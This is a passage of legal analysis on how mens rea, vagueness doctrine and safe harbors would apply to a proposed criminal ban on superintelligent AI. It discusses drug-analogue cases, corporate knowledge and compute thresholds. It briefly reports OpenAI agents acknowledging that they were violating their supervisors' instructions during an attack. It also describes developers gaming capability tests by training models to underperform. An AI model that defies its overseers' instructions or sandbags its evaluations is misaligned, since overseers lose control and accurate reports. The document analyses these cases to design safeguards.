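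*Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned two doctors sentenced to more than 20 years for prescribing opioids. Federal law forbids people to "knowingly or intentionally" distribute these drugs except as authorized, and a regulation authorizes only prescriptions for a "legitimate medical purpose". The government wanted to convict any doctor who had not made an objectively reasonable effort to follow that rule. The Supreme Court required proof that the doctor knew or intended that the prescription was unauthorized. The Court reasoned that because the regulation was so general, a lower standard could punish useful medical care near the limit of what the regulation allowed.

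A judge would probably treat an AI ban the same way if it carried 20 years in prison and didn't mention mens rea. Training models is a common and mostly lawful activity, like owning a rifle, and a developer can be mistaken about what a model can do, as Staples said he was about his gun. The government would compare the largest models to the hand grenades in *Freed*, which owners should expect the law to regulate. That comparison is fair for a frontier laboratory but not for someone who downloads a free model.

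But the presumption applies only when a statute doesn't specify a mental state. Tom's Guide reports that S. 5493 punishes people who "recklessly violate" it, and a judge could not replace that word with "knowingly" just because the penalty is severe.

### How mens rea can save doubtful wording

*Screws v. United States* (1945) is the leading example of a court upholding an uncertain law because it required proof of the defendant's state of mind. Claude Screws, a Georgia sheriff, and two other officers arrested Robert Hall, a Black man, on a charge of stealing a tire, and beat him to death. Prosecutors charged them under a federal law against "willfully" depriving people of their constitutional rights while acting as officials. The officers argued that nobody could list those rights, because courts kept recognizing new ones.

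Justice William O. Douglas, writing for four justices, agreed that this would be a serious objection if an official could commit the crime by accident. He avoided the problem by reading "willfully" to require a purpose to deprive someone of a right that the Constitution or earlier decisions had already made definite. An official who sets out to do that, he reasoned, can't complain of a lack of warning. The Court ordered a new trial because the judge hadn't explained this requirement to the jury, and the second jury acquitted the officers.

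*Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994) involved a federal law against selling drug paraphernalia, meaning items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. The law didn't mention any state of mind, but the Supreme Court read a knowledge requirement into it. Prosecutors had to prove that Lana Acty, who owned an Iowa business, knew customers in general were likely to use her goods with drugs, but not that she knew the goods met the legal definition of paraphernalia. The Court upheld the convictions of Acty and her business. It rejected her vagueness claim, relying on the knowledge requirement and on the statute's list of example items and factors for judging others.

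In both cases, the justices could describe what the defendant had to know or intend in clearer words than the statute used. A sheriff can know that a suspect has a right to a trial, and a shopkeeper can know what her customers do with the pipes she sells.

### Drugs that are "substantially similar"

The federal drug-analogue law of 1986 is the closest precedent for a law against AI systems that nobody has listed yet. It treats a substance as a banned drug if the substance is meant for human consumption, has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug, and has, or is claimed or intended to have, a similar effect on the nervous system.

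In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), Judge Lewis Babcock of the federal district court in Colorado held that the definition was too vague as applied to the drug AET. Upjohn had once sold AET as an antidepressant, and at the time of the case anyone could still order it from two chemical manufacturers. Prosecutors claimed it was substantially similar to two listed hallucinogens, DMT and DET. One DEA chemist agreed because all three belong to the same chemical family, but another disagreed because their amine groups, the parts of the molecule that contain nitrogen, differ. The first chemist conceded that reputable scientists didn't agree on how to measure similarity.

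Judge Babcock also found that a federal prosecutor had earlier declined to charge the defendant, Forbes, over AET because the prosecutor concluded it wasn't an analogue. Forbes had obtained a DEA report describing that decision and the disagreement among the government's chemists. Babcock concluded that, under those circumstances, a person could only guess whether AET was illegal. He read the definition of an analogue as not requiring a defendant to know that the structures were similar, so a conviction would depend entirely on a "battle of the experts" at trial.

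The DEA later solved the problem by listing the drug by name. Erowid's *AET Legal Status* dates the emergency listing to March 1993 and the permanent one to September 1994. According to the Federal Register notice (1994), the agency first came across AET at a secret laboratory in Nevada in 1986, so it had years to list the drug before it prosecuted Forbes.

Other courts have mostly upheld the analogue law. In *United States v. Carlson* (1996), an appeals court rejected a challenge to the phrase "substantially similar" that relied on *Forbes*. In 2003, Chief Judge William Wilkins wrote the opinion upholding Richard Klecker's conviction for distributing Foxy, an unlisted drug. In *United States v. Fisher* (2002), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the law as applied to GBL, which the body quickly converts into the illegal drug GHB. Nobody disputed that conversion. A dispute over whether a model "exceeds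 human performance" would look more like the AET case, because AI researchers disagree about how to measure performance as well as about the result.

### What an analogue seller must know

In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court settled what state of mind prosecutors must prove in drug-analogue cases. Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", powders with effects like cocaine's, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth, but labeled them "not for human consumption" and stated that some contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. The trial judge told the jury that McFadden was guilty if he knowingly distributed a substance with effects substantially similar to a controlled drug's and intended people to consume it.

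The Court held that this wasn't enough, and that the government must prove a defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. It can show that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what the substance was. Or it can show that he knew the specific substance and the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the analogue law. McFadden argued that the law would be too vague unless prosecutors always had to prove he knew those features. The Court answered that the statute was unambiguous on this point, and that a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness in any case because it narrows the crime and limits prosecutors' discretion.

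Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but thought that knowing a drug's identity shouldn't be enough, because a person can know what a drug is without knowing that it is controlled. His example was dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, which are both used as cough suppressants and as recreational drugs. Only hydrocodone is a controlled substance, and few people would know that. Rory Little, analyzing the decision for SCOTUSblog, called this disagreement "small (but not unimportant)". It would matter more for AI. A developer always knows the identity of her own model, so if knowing the identity were enough, the knowledge requirement would not protect any developer who trained a banned model.

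The Tenth Circuit enforced the knowledge requirement in *United States v. Makkar* (2015). Two Oklahoma shopkeepers had sold herbal incense, and the trial judge let the jury infer that they knew about its chemical structure from their knowledge that it affected people like marijuana. In an opinion by future Justice Neil Gorsuch, the court rejected that inference and overturned their analogue convictions. By the same reasoning, prosecutors couldn't prove that a developer knew her model could automate AI research just by showing that she knew it was very good at writing software.

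An AI statute could allow both of the ways to prove knowledge in *McFadden*. Prosecutors could prove that the department had told a developer that the law covered her model, or that she knew the test results that brought it within the definition. They could also use circumstantial evidence, since the Court accepted that juries may infer knowledge from concealment or evasive behavior. McFadden's labels could support that inference, because a seller who borrows a statute's wording has probably read it. A developer who marketed a research model as "not for AI development" might likewise help prosecutors prove knowledge.

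### A trap for careful people

The Pennsylvania law in *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979) required doctors who performed abortions to try to save the fetus if it was viable, meaning able to survive outside the womb, or if there was "sufficient reason to believe that the fetus may be viable". This was an uncertain expert judgment, and a doctor who got it wrong could face criminal liability even if the mistake was honest.

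The Supreme Court struck the provision down by six votes to three. It couldn't tell whether "sufficient reason" referred to the doctor's own judgment or to what other doctors would have thought, and it couldn't tell how "may be viable" differed from "viable". Doctors had to estimate viability from several uncertain facts, including the fetus's weight and age, and experts often disagreed. The Court concluded that without a state-of-mind requirement for that estimate, the law was little more than a trap for people acting in good faith.

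Pennsylvania did have a mental element of a sort, because its homicide law required some fault in causing the death. The Court replied that this covered the wrong fact. A doctor who performed an abortion knew that the fetus would die, but he might not know whether it had been viable, and the law did not require him to be at fault for misjudging that.

A careless AI bill could repeat this mistake. If it punished anyone who "knowingly trains a system that is an artificial superintelligence", a court might apply "knowingly" only to the training, which nobody does by accident. *Staples* and *Ruan* make that reading less likely, but drafters can rule it out by adding words such as "knowing that the system has the abilities described in this section". *Dobbs* weakened *Colautti* as a precedent, although this part of *Colautti* rested on vagueness.

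### Knowledge of something undefined

Justice Owen Roberts and two colleagues, dissenting in *Screws*, argued that requiring a person to act "willfully" can't fix a vague law, because the requirement doesn't define what the law forbids. By their reasoning, Congress could not fix a vague ban on superintelligence by requiring that a developer know she is building one, if nobody can say what one is.

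Suppose two companies train identical models and get identical test results. One chief executive tells her staff, "We have built a superintelligence." The other tells his that the model is an excellent tool. If the statute doesn't define "superintelligence", a jury might find that only the first executive had the required mens rea. She might then be sentenced to 20 years in prison and he might be acquitted, though they built the same thing, knew the same facts about it and differed only in how they described it.

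The best reply is that a knowledge requirement can work without settling every borderline case, as long as some cases are clear. Douglas did not list every constitutional right. He limited the crime to officials who intended to violate a right that was already definite, so defendants got the benefit of any doubt about newer rights. A ban could similarly apply only to a developer who knows that her system outperforms the best people at every mental task anyone has tested. She could hardly claim surprise, and a developer with a borderline system would not be guilty.

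That reply works only if someone has identified the core. By the time of *Screws*, courts had been doing so for decades, but no court has done it for superintelligence. Congress would therefore have to define the core in the statute, as a list of abilities or test results, and that definition would provide most of the notice. Requiring knowledge would help to a smaller degree, by protecting a developer who made an honest mistake about whether her model met the definition. It would do less to prevent arbitrary enforcement, because prosecutors would still choose which executives to accuse of knowing.

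### Which risk a reckless developer disregards

S. 5493 reportedly requires a lower mental state than knowledge. In their statement introducing the bill, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, the sponsors come close to accusing the companies of recklessness, saying that they "claim they recognize these dangers" and yet "are racing ahead". To convict someone, though, a prosecutor would have to identify the risk the defendant ignored.

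To "recklessly violate" the ban could mean ignoring the risk that the system has a forbidden ability, the risk that it will hurt people, or the risk that the project is illegal. Which risk counts would decide many cases. Suppose a company thinks its model may be able to hack into well-protected computers, so it keeps the model on an isolated machine under guard. A jury could easily acquit the company of ignoring the risk of harm. But these precautions don't change what the model can do, so if the relevant risk is that the model has the forbidden ability, the company is reckless unless it had a good enough reason to go on.

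The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect developers of advanced models from liability for "critical harms" that they did not "intentionally or recklessly cause", if they met certain publication requirements. Because that wording ties recklessness to harm, it would be too weak for a ban meant to work before anyone is hurt. The clearest choice for a ban is to require recklessness about the risk that the system has an ability the statute describes, with an exception for guarded safety tests. A jury could then consider a fact about the model, and a company would not commit a crime by testing it carefully.

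The precursor traits make recklessness harder to apply. If a precursor trait is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, the jury would have to decide whether the developer ignored a risk that the model had a trait that might someday lead to superintelligence. This is another reason to make the six traits a complete list.

The Model Penal Code doesn't set a percentage for a "substantial" risk. Jurors have to weigh how likely the result was, how bad it would be, and why the defendant took the risk. A surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill a patient is not reckless if the patient would certainly die without it. An AI executive could similarly argue that a 2 percent chance of producing a forbidden ability was worth taking for a new cancer drug. Prosecutors would answer that Congress had already weighed the benefits when it passed the ban. The statute should settle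 this, perhaps by dropping the word "unjustifiable" and listing the only permitted reasons for taking the risk.

### What OpenAI's statements about Astra would prove

A warning can be strong evidence that a developer foresaw a result, though it is poor evidence that the developer wanted it. OpenAI's statements about Astra in August and September 2026 show how much such evidence would prove if a law had already made it a crime to keep using a model with cyber abilities like those at OpenAI's Critical level.

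OpenAI's announcement on 7 August that it could not rule out this level would prove that the company was aware of the possibility, but would not by itself prove that the risk was substantial. To prove that, prosecutors would need the test results and the staff's own estimates. An internal message from that week putting the chance at 60 percent would be strong evidence of recklessness, while one putting it at 1 percent would help the defense.

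After OpenAI announced on 1 September that it believed Astra met the level, prosecutors could try to prove knowledge, and the company's best defense would be that its internal standard differed from the statute's. If the law required knowledge, the crime would therefore begin around 1 September. If it required recklessness, the crime would begin at some point in the preceding 25 days, and the jury would have to decide when a possibility had become a substantial risk. A law that required only negligence could cover conduct before 6 August if a competent laboratory would have tested the model sooner.

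OpenAI's quick pause of some Astra work would help its defense if the crime were ignoring a risk of harm. The pause would help less if the crime were continuing to use a model that might have the forbidden ability, because other work on Astra went on.

Most warnings by AI companies are less specific. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. An executive who knows that AI in general is dangerous isn't necessarily aware of a risk from one model, just as a driver who knows that cars kill tens of thousands of Americans every year isn't reckless each time she drives to work. The companies' earlier promises to stop or pause, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted, are somewhat better evidence because they show the companies had thought about when to stop. Prosecutors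 would still have to prove that a company saw the same danger in the model it was building.

A company's announcement is also weak evidence against its employees. It may show what the people who wrote and approved it believed, but an engineer on another team might never have read it.

Executives may stop writing warnings if prosecutors can use those warnings to convict them, which is another reason to protect people who file required reports. Silence wouldn't be a complete defense, because the test results would still be evidence, unless the company had decided not to run the tests.

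### Not testing

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts have long treated some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. A Hong Kong company, Pentalpha, bought one of SEB's fryers and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's. The Court held that a defendant is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both conditions. Although the case was civil, the Court drew the test from criminal law.

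A laboratory would meet this standard if an engineer reported that a model had very probably learned to hack, the executives believed her, and they canceled next week's hacking test to avoid getting a result. A small company that couldn't afford the hacking test would not meet the standard, and neither would one whose staff had never considered the question. Executives who thought there was a 20 percent chance that the model had learned to hack would probably not meet it either, because 20 percent is not a high probability.

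A recklessness standard would close most of that gap. A developer who sees a 20 percent chance of a forbidden ability and continues without testing may well be ignoring a substantial risk, whatever its reason for skipping the test. The best argument for the standard in S. 5493 is that it gives developers a reason to test, since a good test can show that the risk is small, whereas a knowledge requirement rewards them for stopping their inquiries early.

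Neither standard covers a developer who honestly never thinks about the danger. Drafters could deal with this by requiring tests at fixed points in training and making it a lesser crime to skip one. The prosecution would then have to prove only that the developer knew the training run had reached one of those points and didn't do the test.

### Dividing knowledge among staff

A large company can also arrange its work so that no single employee knows enough to be guilty. One team could know that a model passed a hacking test, another team could know that the company planned to keep using it, and the lawyers could know that the law forbids using such a model.

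The Bank of New England made a similar argument. Banks must report a customer's cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On dozens of occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough withdrew more than that at one of the bank's Boston branches by presenting several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. At trial, the judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, and others knew the other parts, the bank knew them all. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, and the First Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

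Later courts have been more cautious. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to let a jury combine innocent employees' knowledge to show that a company had knowingly made false claims to the government. The First Circuit itself had required more than pooled facts to prove that the bank acted willfully, and found evidence of flagrant indifference to the reporting duty. The doctrine also applies only to the company, so an engineer who knew one fact out of three would still be innocent.

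AI agents could make this problem worse. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages that, according to Axios, acknowledged they were violating their human supervisors' instructions. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but no court has established that this rule covers what a program writes in a log. As laboratories leave more research to AI, crucial facts about a model may be in files that no employee has read.

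Drafters could address both problems by requiring each developer to name a safety officer who receives every test result and every serious alert from monitoring its AI agents. Prosecutors could then prove what that officer knew, and a company that withheld results from the officer would clearly be breaking the rule.

### Executives who did not ask

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, for rodent contamination of food in its Baltimore warehouse. Park, who was fined $250, had delegated sanitation to others. Under the federal food law, prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended or knew of the violations, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct them and failed to do so. Showing that he was powerless to prevent them would have been a defense.

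Courts have accepted that rule for minor crimes with small penalties, including some jail time. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak. Sanders and Casar might like to apply the rule to the head of an AI laboratory, but a 20-year sentence on that basis would far exceed what courts have allowed, and after *Staples* a court wouldn't read a statute to permit one unless Congress had said so very clearly.

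Under a recklessness standard, prosecutors would have to prove that the executive personally saw the risk. A chief executive who told her staff not to send her bad test results would risk conviction, because the instruction suggests that she expected some. One who sincerely assumed that the safety team was handling everything would be only negligent, which is not enough to convict under this standard.

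Congress has dealt with this excuse before. After the Enron accounting scandal, it required the chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies to certify their financial reports. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the legal requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification is willful. An AI law could require a chief executive to sign a similar statement before every large training run.

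The signature wouldn't guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification law. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. An AI certificate should therefore cover facts that the executive can check herself, such as the scores on each required test and the date she read them. If it only stated that the model was lawful, she could claim she had believed her staff.

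## Safe harbors and how developers could exploit them

A chief executive who has to certify a training run will want to know what she can do without any risk of prison, and she can't learn that from a vague definition. Congress could add a safe harbor, which describes conduct that prosecutors cannot punish. For example, the statute might exempt training runs that use fewer than 10^24 operations, whatever "superintelligence" turns out to mean.

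Everything inside the safe harbor is certainly lawful. Some conduct outside it is plainly criminal, such as deliberately building a system that beats the best people at every task the statute lists. The legality of other conduct outside it is doubtful, but a developer faces that doubt only by choosing to leave the harbor.

*Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) suggests that courts would accept this. A federal regulation required drivers carrying dangerous cargo to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". A Boyce truck loaded with carbon bisulphide exploded in the Holland Tunnel and injured about 60 people. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation 6–3, reasoning that someone who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct can fairly bear the risk of crossing the line. But prosecutors had to prove that a safer practicable route existed and that the company knew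 of it or willfully failed to look for it. A safe harbor would give AI developers a safer option that they could look up.

A safe harbor would not replace a definition, though. If Congress banned "superintelligence" without defining it and protected only tiny models, almost the whole industry would be unsure whether the ban covered it. Companies afraid of a 20-year sentence would treat the edge of the safe harbor as the real limit, and prosecutors would still have no standard for deciding whom to charge. A safe harbor helps most when it covers ordinary AI businesses. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill lists no safe harbor.

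### Exemptions, defenses and presumptions

Drafters can make a safe harbor strong or weak. Suppose a company trains a model below the size limit, the model turns out to have a forbidden ability, and prosecutors find an email in which an engineer warned that this might happen.

| Kind of harbor | The company has complete logs | The company has lost its logs |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption that prosecutors must disprove | Acquittal | Acquittal, unless prosecutors can reconstruct the total |
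| Affirmative defense that the company must prove | Acquittal | Possible conviction |
| Presumption that the company was not reckless | Possible conviction | Possible conviction |

Only the exemption and the affirmative defense end liability. They differ in who has to prove that the company met the conditions. In *Smith v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress may put the burden of proving a defense on the defendant unless the defense would disprove an element of the crime. A small developer with poor records could struggle to meet that burden.

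The presumption gives much weaker protection. It could shift the burden of proof to the other side in a civil lawsuit, but it adds little in a criminal trial, where prosecutors already have to prove recklessness. An executive couldn't rely on it when signing her certificate, because a jury could still convict her based on the engineer's email.

An exemption for small models would also protect a developer who knows that hers is dangerous. Congress could end the protection once she learns that the model has a forbidden ability, and require her to stop work and report it.

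### Harbors for doctors and hospitals

Health care may have the longest list of criminal safe harbors in American law. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony to knowingly and willfully pay or accept anything of value in return for business that federal health programs pay for. The maximum prison sentence was five years in 1999 and is now ten. The law's wording covered many harmless arrangements, so in 1987 Congress required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to describe practices that would not be crimes. The department's inspector general published the first safe harbors, covering ten areas, in 1991. After additions in 1999, there were 23 (HHS Office of Inspector General, 1999).

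Some of the conditions are numerical limits. Under one safe harbor for small health-care ventures, investors who do business with the venture or can send it patients may hold no more than 40 percent of the investment, and no more than 40 percent of revenue may come from business that investors bring in. A clinic can check both figures before it pays a dividend.

A clinic at 41 percent loses its protection but hasn't necessarily broken the law, because prosecutors still have to prove that someone paid for referrals. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare and State Health Care Programs* (1999) explains that an arrangement outside the harbors may be entirely lawful, an obvious crime, or a minor violation for which "there is no way to predict the degree of risk". The office invited people in that last, doubtful group to ask for advice.

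By contrast, under the Stark law, a separate civil law on doctors' referrals, failing to meet an exception is itself a violation, as FindLaw's *HHS Office Of Inspector General Publishes New And Revised Anti-Kickback Safe Harbors* points out. An AI ban written this way would have very clear limits, but it would forbid everything Congress forgot to exempt.

Health-care companies soon found ways to exploit the safe harbors. Hospitals could safely hire doctors under contracts of at least a year, a condition meant to stop them from adjusting a doctor's pay to match referrals. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare and State Health Care Programs* (1994) describes how a hospital gets around this condition. It signs a one-year contract with a doctor, then signs another the next month for a slightly different service, at a price influenced by the previous month's referrals, so the doctor's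 pay changes every month even though each contract lasts a year.

The inspector general responded with narrow changes. Relias Media's *OIG offers clarifications on existing safe harbors* reports that the 1999 rules added a requirement aimed at overlapping contracts and another that the space or services be reasonably necessary for a commercially reasonable purpose. The office also counted only assets related to health care toward a $50 million asset test, because companies might merge with an unrelated business to reach it.

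People who had relied on the old wording asked for a grace period. The office refused to set one but said it would use its discretion to be fair to those who were restructuring in good faith. Developers facing 20 years in prison should get more protection than that. When officials tighten an AI safe harbor, the new conditions should apply only to training runs that start afterward.

### Trading plans and private knowledge

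Like AI developers, executives who sell their company's shares often know things that officials and the public don't. Rule 10b5-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, lets an executive with no important secret information set up a plan that fixes the amount, price and timing of future trades. If she later learns bad news, the planned sales can go ahead. The SEC (2022) describes this as an affirmative defense to insider trading.

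At first an executive could adopt a plan one day and sell shares the next. In *Gaming the System* (2021), Larcker, Lynch and colleagues examined more than 20,000 plans and found that sales tended to come before unusually large price falls when the plan had a short waiting period, covered only one trade, or began trading before the company announced results for the quarter in which the executive adopted it. Honest planning would be unlikely to produce such good timing so often, though this doesn't prove that any particular executive cheated.

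The case of Terren Peizer, chairman of the health company Ontrak, shows how the abuse worked. On 13 August 2021, about an hour after a colleague confirmed that the company would probably lose its largest customer, he set up a plan to sell shares, and he began selling on the next trading day. Ontrak announced the loss on 19 August, and its share price fell by more than 44 percent. The old rule already required good faith, so a jury could convict him in 2024, but prosecutors had to prove what he knew when he adopted the plan.

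The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* added conditions in December 2022 to deal with this kind of abuse. According to JD Supra, directors and officers now have to wait until 90 days after adopting a plan or two business days after the company reports results for the quarter in which they adopted it, whichever is later. Most other people wait 30 days. Under these rules, Peizer couldn't have used his August plan until November, when his secret would have been worthless. A court can check whether someone waited long enough without deciding what anyone knew.

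The SEC also made it harder to keep adjusting a plan. BakerHostetler explains that a change to the amount, price or timing counts as a new plan and starts a new waiting period, and that an insider can use only one single-trade plan in 12 months. According to TSCPA's *SEC Amends Rule and Adopts New Disclosures on Insider Trading*, the SEC now also restricts overlapping plans, which could let an executive carry out the favorable ones and cancel the rest.

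### Four harbors for AI developers

A superintelligence law could offer several harbors at once, so that a developer who doesn't qualify for one might qualify for another.

| Harbor | Condition | What the developer knows in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | Fewer than 10^24 training operations, counted by the statute's method | The planned total |
| Tested training | An independent laboratory tests a saved copy each time the operations double, and training stops if the model passes a stated score | The test dates and the limits, though not the results |
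| Licensed safety research | A license names the model, the dangerous ability, the staff and the computers | Exactly what the license permits |
| Narrow systems | The system accepts and produces only listed kinds of data, such as protein sequences and structures | The system's design |

The safe harbor for small models gives developers the clearest notice and is probably the easiest to exploit. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes ways to improve a model while keeping its recorded training compute low. These include fine-tuning, distillation, and enlarging a trained model instead of training a larger one from scratch. The paper estimates that enlarging a trained model saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute.

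They recommend counting further training once it exceeds 15 percent of the original amount. If Congress copied that figure without saying that separate rounds add up, a developer could run three rounds of 14 percent each, and none of the 42 percent increase would count. For models trained to imitate others, they suggest assuming that imitation reduced the computation needed by up to a factor of ten. A statute could account for this by multiplying the imitator's own total by ten. A company that used 2 × 10^23 operations would then be counted as using 2 × 10^24 and lose the safe harbor, while a hobbyist who used 10^20 would remain far inside it.

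The multiplier is crude, but developers can apply it without knowing how much computing went into the model they imitated. This matters when the model belongs to a rival, because someone who copies a closed model by extracting its key features is unlikely to have its training records. Senators introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* in August to stop foreign adversaries from copying closed American models this way.

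Extra computing after training is harder to control. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of computing to run a model can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. If so, a model trained with just under 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with nearly 10^26. The safe harbor should therefore protect people who train or keep a small model, but not those who run it with more than a stated amount of computing per task.

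The tested-training harbor would suit a company that wants to build something larger. The laboratory would test the model each time the total number of training operations doubled, which happens six times between 10^24 and 10^26, and once more at the end. A company might choose a lenient laboratory, train the model to do badly on the tests, or withhold the software that brings out the model's best performance. Officials could prevent much of this by assigning the laboratory, requiring the company to hand over that software, and letting testers train a copy of the model further to recover hidden skills.

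A company could also, like Peizer, act on what it secretly knows. It could learn from a secret small run that the large one will produce a hacking ability, then register the large run to gain legal protection beforehand. Drafters could borrow the SEC's fixes by requiring a 30-day wait after registration, during which officials can inspect earlier results, and by treating any change in the data, method or size as a new plan. A company that registered five runs and abandoned four should have to report the test results of all five.

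Even a test run honestly can miss an ability the model has. If passing the test exempts the developer from the ban, the developer goes unpunished and the public bears the consequences. Congress might accept that risk for models that pass by a wide margin, but offer no protection to developers whose models barely pass.

Safety researchers need a safe harbor because some of them deliberately give a model a dangerous ability so they can learn how to detect or remove it. Federal drug law already has a similar provision. A scientist who wants to study a drug in the most restricted category must register with the DEA and submit a protocol stating the purpose of the research, the amount of the drug, the location and the security arrangements. If an AI license listed similar details, a jury could compare them with what the researcher did instead of deciding what counts as "safety research" in general.

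The likely abuse is that a company gets a research license for a hacking model and then uses the model to improve a product. The license could confine the model to named computers and forbid any commercial use of the model, its copies or the data it produces. But an engineer who discovers a better training method under the license will still know it when she moves to the product team, and a ban on using ideas would be nearly impossible to enforce. Publishing the harmless findings would at least keep the company from being the only one to benefit from them.

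Narrow systems need their own safe harbor because they can be large. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train, so it would not qualify for the small-model harbor. Drafters might define a narrow system by its training data, such as by requiring that at least 60 percent be biological. But a developer with 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text could qualify by adding 15 trillion tokens of protein data, repeating data if necessary, much as a health-care company might have merged with an unrelated business to pass the $50 million test.

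A safe harbor defined by a list of permitted inputs and outputs is harder to manipulate. A model that accepts only protein sequences can't take instructions in English, whatever its developer calls it. The developer could still connect it to a general model, so the safe harbor should cover only the protein model, and the ordinary rules should apply to the combined system. The safe harbor should also protect the developer only from the superintelligence ban, not from other laws, because a protein model might help someone design a biological weapon.

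### Deposits of $9,500

People also exploit numerical limits by splitting one large thing into several small ones. In 1986, Congress outlawed structuring, which means splitting up a cash transaction to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule that the Bank of New England had violated.

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. When he returned to pay $100,000 in cash, an official told him the casino would have to report any cash payment over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks, where he bought checks for less than $10,000 each. According to the dissenting justices, the Ratzlafs canceled a purchase when a bank told them that buying two checks would require a report.

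In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. Congress had punished only people who "willfully" broke the rule, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg read this to require proof that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. It was not enough that he knew banks had to file reports and tried to avoid them. She noted that people have innocent reasons for staying under a limit. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. In the 1860s, when the government taxed checks of $20 or more, a careful person could lawfully pay with two $10 checks.

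Justice Harry Blackmun argued in dissent that someone who divides up cash to avoid a report already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions, so he can hardly claim a lack of notice. Most appeals courts had already taken that view, and Congress adopted it later in 1994 by removing the requirement. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant knew about the reports and structured the transaction to avoid them.

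Ginsburg's shopkeeper example turned out to be realistic. In 2013, the tax authorities seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and made deposits below $10,000. Prosecutors never charged her, and the government eventually dropped the case. In 2019, Congress barred the tax authorities from seizing money for structuring unless it came from an illegal source or someone had structured it to hide another crime.

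### Drafting an anti-evasion clause

A short clause to stop developers from doing the same with training runs might read:

> A developer loses the protection of the small-model harbor if it arranges its training for the purpose of avoiding the limit.

The clause passes one test for vagueness, since under *Williams* whether a person had a given purpose is a true-or-false question that a jury can answer. Its serious flaw is that it would take the safe harbor away from companies that use it as Congress intended. A company that plans a run of 9 × 10^23 operations because the limit is 10^24 has the purpose the clause describes, so it would lose the harbor.

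The penalties the sponsors announced for attempts to "violate or circumvent" the ban have a similar problem. If "circumvent" adds anything to "violate", it must cover some conduct that the ban allows, and developers would have to guess which conduct. A court could apply the rule of lenity and treat the two words as meaning the same thing, but then the clause would not cover developers who evade the ban without violating it.

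In 1994 the inspector general proposed disregarding any transaction meant to look as if it fit a safe harbor when its form did not accurately reflect its "substance". That test works fairly well for an office lease, because investigators can ask whether the tenant ever used the office. The substance of a training run is less clear when one model has learned from another's answers. FindLaw reports that the inspector general's office didn't adopt the general clause in 1999, although it still claimed the power to look past a transaction's form to find disguised kickbacks.

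A draft of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included a test based on performance. It covered any model trained with enough computing that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The test would have accounted for improvements in training methods, but a developer would have had to compare its model with a hypothetical one, using benchmarks that the bill didn't name. Legislators dropped the wording from the final version. In a criminal law, such a test would bring back most of the uncertainty that a compute limit removes.

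Drafters can avoid asking about purpose by adding related runs together:

> All training by the same developer, or by companies under common control, within any 24 months counts as one run if a later run started from a model that an earlier run produced or if the developer merged the resulting models.

The two clauses give different results for the same conduct when the limit is 10^24 operations.

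| What the developer does | Purpose clause | Adding runs together |
|---|---|---|
| Trains one model with 9 × 10^23 operations because of the limit | Could lose the harbor | Keeps it |
| Trains four models with 4 × 10^23 each, then merges them to avoid the limit | Loses it, if prosecutors prove the purpose | Loses it |
| Trains two unrelated models with 8 × 10^23 each for separate customers | Keeps it | Keeps it |
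| Adds 4 × 10^23 to a year-old model of 8 × 10^23 for a new product | Keeps it | Loses it |
| Waits 25 months to continue a run, to avoid the limit | Loses it, if prosecutors prove the purpose | Keeps it |

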